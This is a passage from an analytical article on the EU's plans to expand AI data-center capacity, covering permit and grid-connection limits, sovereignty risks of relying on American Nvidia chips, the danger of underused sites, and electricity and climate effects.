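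The Act would limit the time for permits to 12 months and require countries to designate areas for faster construction within six months of its entry into force, according to Euronews' *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (2026). Projects that meet sustainability criteria would also get priority for grid connections. In the formula above, a faster permit shortens *S*, which makes no difference while *G* is 84 months. Priority shortens *G* for the project that gets it, but other projects then wait longer because no power lines have been added. A separate EU plan, the Grids Package, addresses the lines themselves. It also encourages countries to favor projects that are ready to build over those that applied first, which should free some of the power that companies have reserved but not used.

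To triple its data center capacity in five to seven years, the EU would have to add 3.5 to 5 gigawatts a year. In 2025, customers were expected to take up 0.85 gigawatts of new capacity in all of Europe, including Britain. Even if that figure leaves out some data centers that cloud companies build for themselves, the EU would have to add capacity several times faster than it does today to meet the target.

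### Control with American chips

People disagree about whether the new data centers would make Europe more independent. Nvidia argued in June 2025 that organizations can keep control of their data and comply with local rules by running AI factories on their own premises, even though the chips are American.

The evidence for this is good as far as data is concerned. The US CLOUD Act can require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over customers' data wherever it is stored. A Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US authorities. When Nvidia sells a computer to a French hospital, it does not hold the data on it, so a court order to Nvidia would not produce that data. The hospital would still need an operator without much business in the United States, because the law can also apply to foreign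 companies with a sufficient presence there.

Owning the hardware also protects against a sudden cutoff. After the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, he lost access to a service he depended on. A cloud company can close an account within minutes, but a rack in a European building keeps running even if its maker stops supporting it.

The opposing argument is that the rack will later need spare parts, software updates and eventually a successor, all of which come from Nvidia. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including 17 of the EU's 27 members. It withdrew the rule in May, before the main requirements applied, but a later government could introduce a similar one.

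A supplier can also exploit its customers' dependence without any government's involvement. After the American chipmaker Broadcom bought VMware, whose software many European data centers rely on, customers reported price increases of 800% to 1,500%. Nvidia's customers have some protection because AMD sells competing processors, but AMD is American too, and moving programs written for Nvidia's software to AMD's processors takes time. *NVIDIA's European AI Sovereignty Push* (Patience, 2025) calls the company's European program a compromise that "maintains American technological leadership".

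Local ownership can also end. The Commission gives the example of Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company that supports the login system for government services. The American company Kyndryl planned to buy it.

| Risk | Does a European owner of Nvidia racks avoid it? |
|---|---|
| US order to hand over data | Mostly, if the operator has little US business |
| Sudden suspension of a service | Mostly, for machines already installed |
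| US limits on new chips | No |
| Large price increases by the supplier | Only if switching is practical |
| Sale of the operator to an American company | Only if the government can block it |

European alternatives are strongest in running the data centers. The Commission considers the basic services of the French companies OVHcloud and Scaleway as good as those of their American competitors, though each offers about 80 services, compared with Amazon's 200. The gap is much wider in chips. SiPearl in France has designed a central processor, which a Taiwanese company manufactures, and Axelera AI in the Netherlands designs processors for running models, but neither sells a substitute for an NVL72 rack.

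The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reflects this difference. It sets several levels of sovereignty for cloud services and requires governments to decide which level each of their uses needs. It leaves investment in chips to a revision of a separate law, the Chips Act. Non-European companies call the proposal discriminatory, while Wade argues that it will help the American technology companies Europe is trying to depend on less. She has a point about who would use much of the new capacity, since three of those companies are expected to make up most of the demand.

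A government that wants to protect medical records is better off with a European operator running Nvidia racks than with an American cloud. The same purchase does much less to ensure that the government can expand its computing in 2035, whatever the US government decides. Building faster may even deepen this dependence on American hardware if Europe fills its scarce grid connections with Nvidia equipment before alternatives exist.

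### The case against haste

Interface warns that Europe could end up with large data centers that hardly anyone uses. A 100-megawatt site costs about $5 billion at Huang's prices, or $1 billion a year over five years, and most of that is due whether or not customers come. If the site runs at half capacity, each token costs almost twice as much to produce. By the time demand catches up, a competitor may have processors several times faster.

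Containers let an operator expand in stages by buying ten, seeing whether customers come, and ordering the next ten with newer chips. Quick installation also wastes less of the hardware's life, since a six-month delay uses up a tenth of a five-year lifespan. But the operator still has to reserve land and a grid connection for the full project at the start, and any reserved power that goes unused is unavailable to factories or housing developments.

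Electricity use is the other main objection. REGlobal's *Europe's AI ambitions at risk of gridlock* cites a forecast by the market analysts ICIS that data centers' share of European electricity demand could rise from 3% to 4.5% in 2030 and 5.7% in 2035. The increase by 2030 would be 72 terawatt-hours, slightly more than the increase from electric cars. The strain on the grid could be greater at peak hours. SolarQuarter's *IEA warns Europe must upgrade energy systems* (2025) reports that new data centers could reach 10% of peak demand in Spain and the Netherlands.

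Kauf compared American states, European countries and parts of Asia from 2019 to 2024 and found that electricity prices did not necessarily rise where demand grew. A grid has large fixed costs, which can be spread across more customers if new ones use spare capacity on existing lines. Dublin has little spare capacity, so this argument applies much better to northern Sweden.

The effect on the climate also depends heavily on the site. A container in Sweden runs mostly on hydroelectric, nuclear and wind power, and could replace computing that would otherwise run on gas in Virginia. A developer who can't wait for a grid connection in an old hub may install gas turbines instead, which the Commission expects to increase data centers' direct emissions significantly. Turbines are more tempting when the containers take 14 days to install and the grid queue is seven years, because the lack of power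 would be the only thing keeping the containers from starting years earlier.
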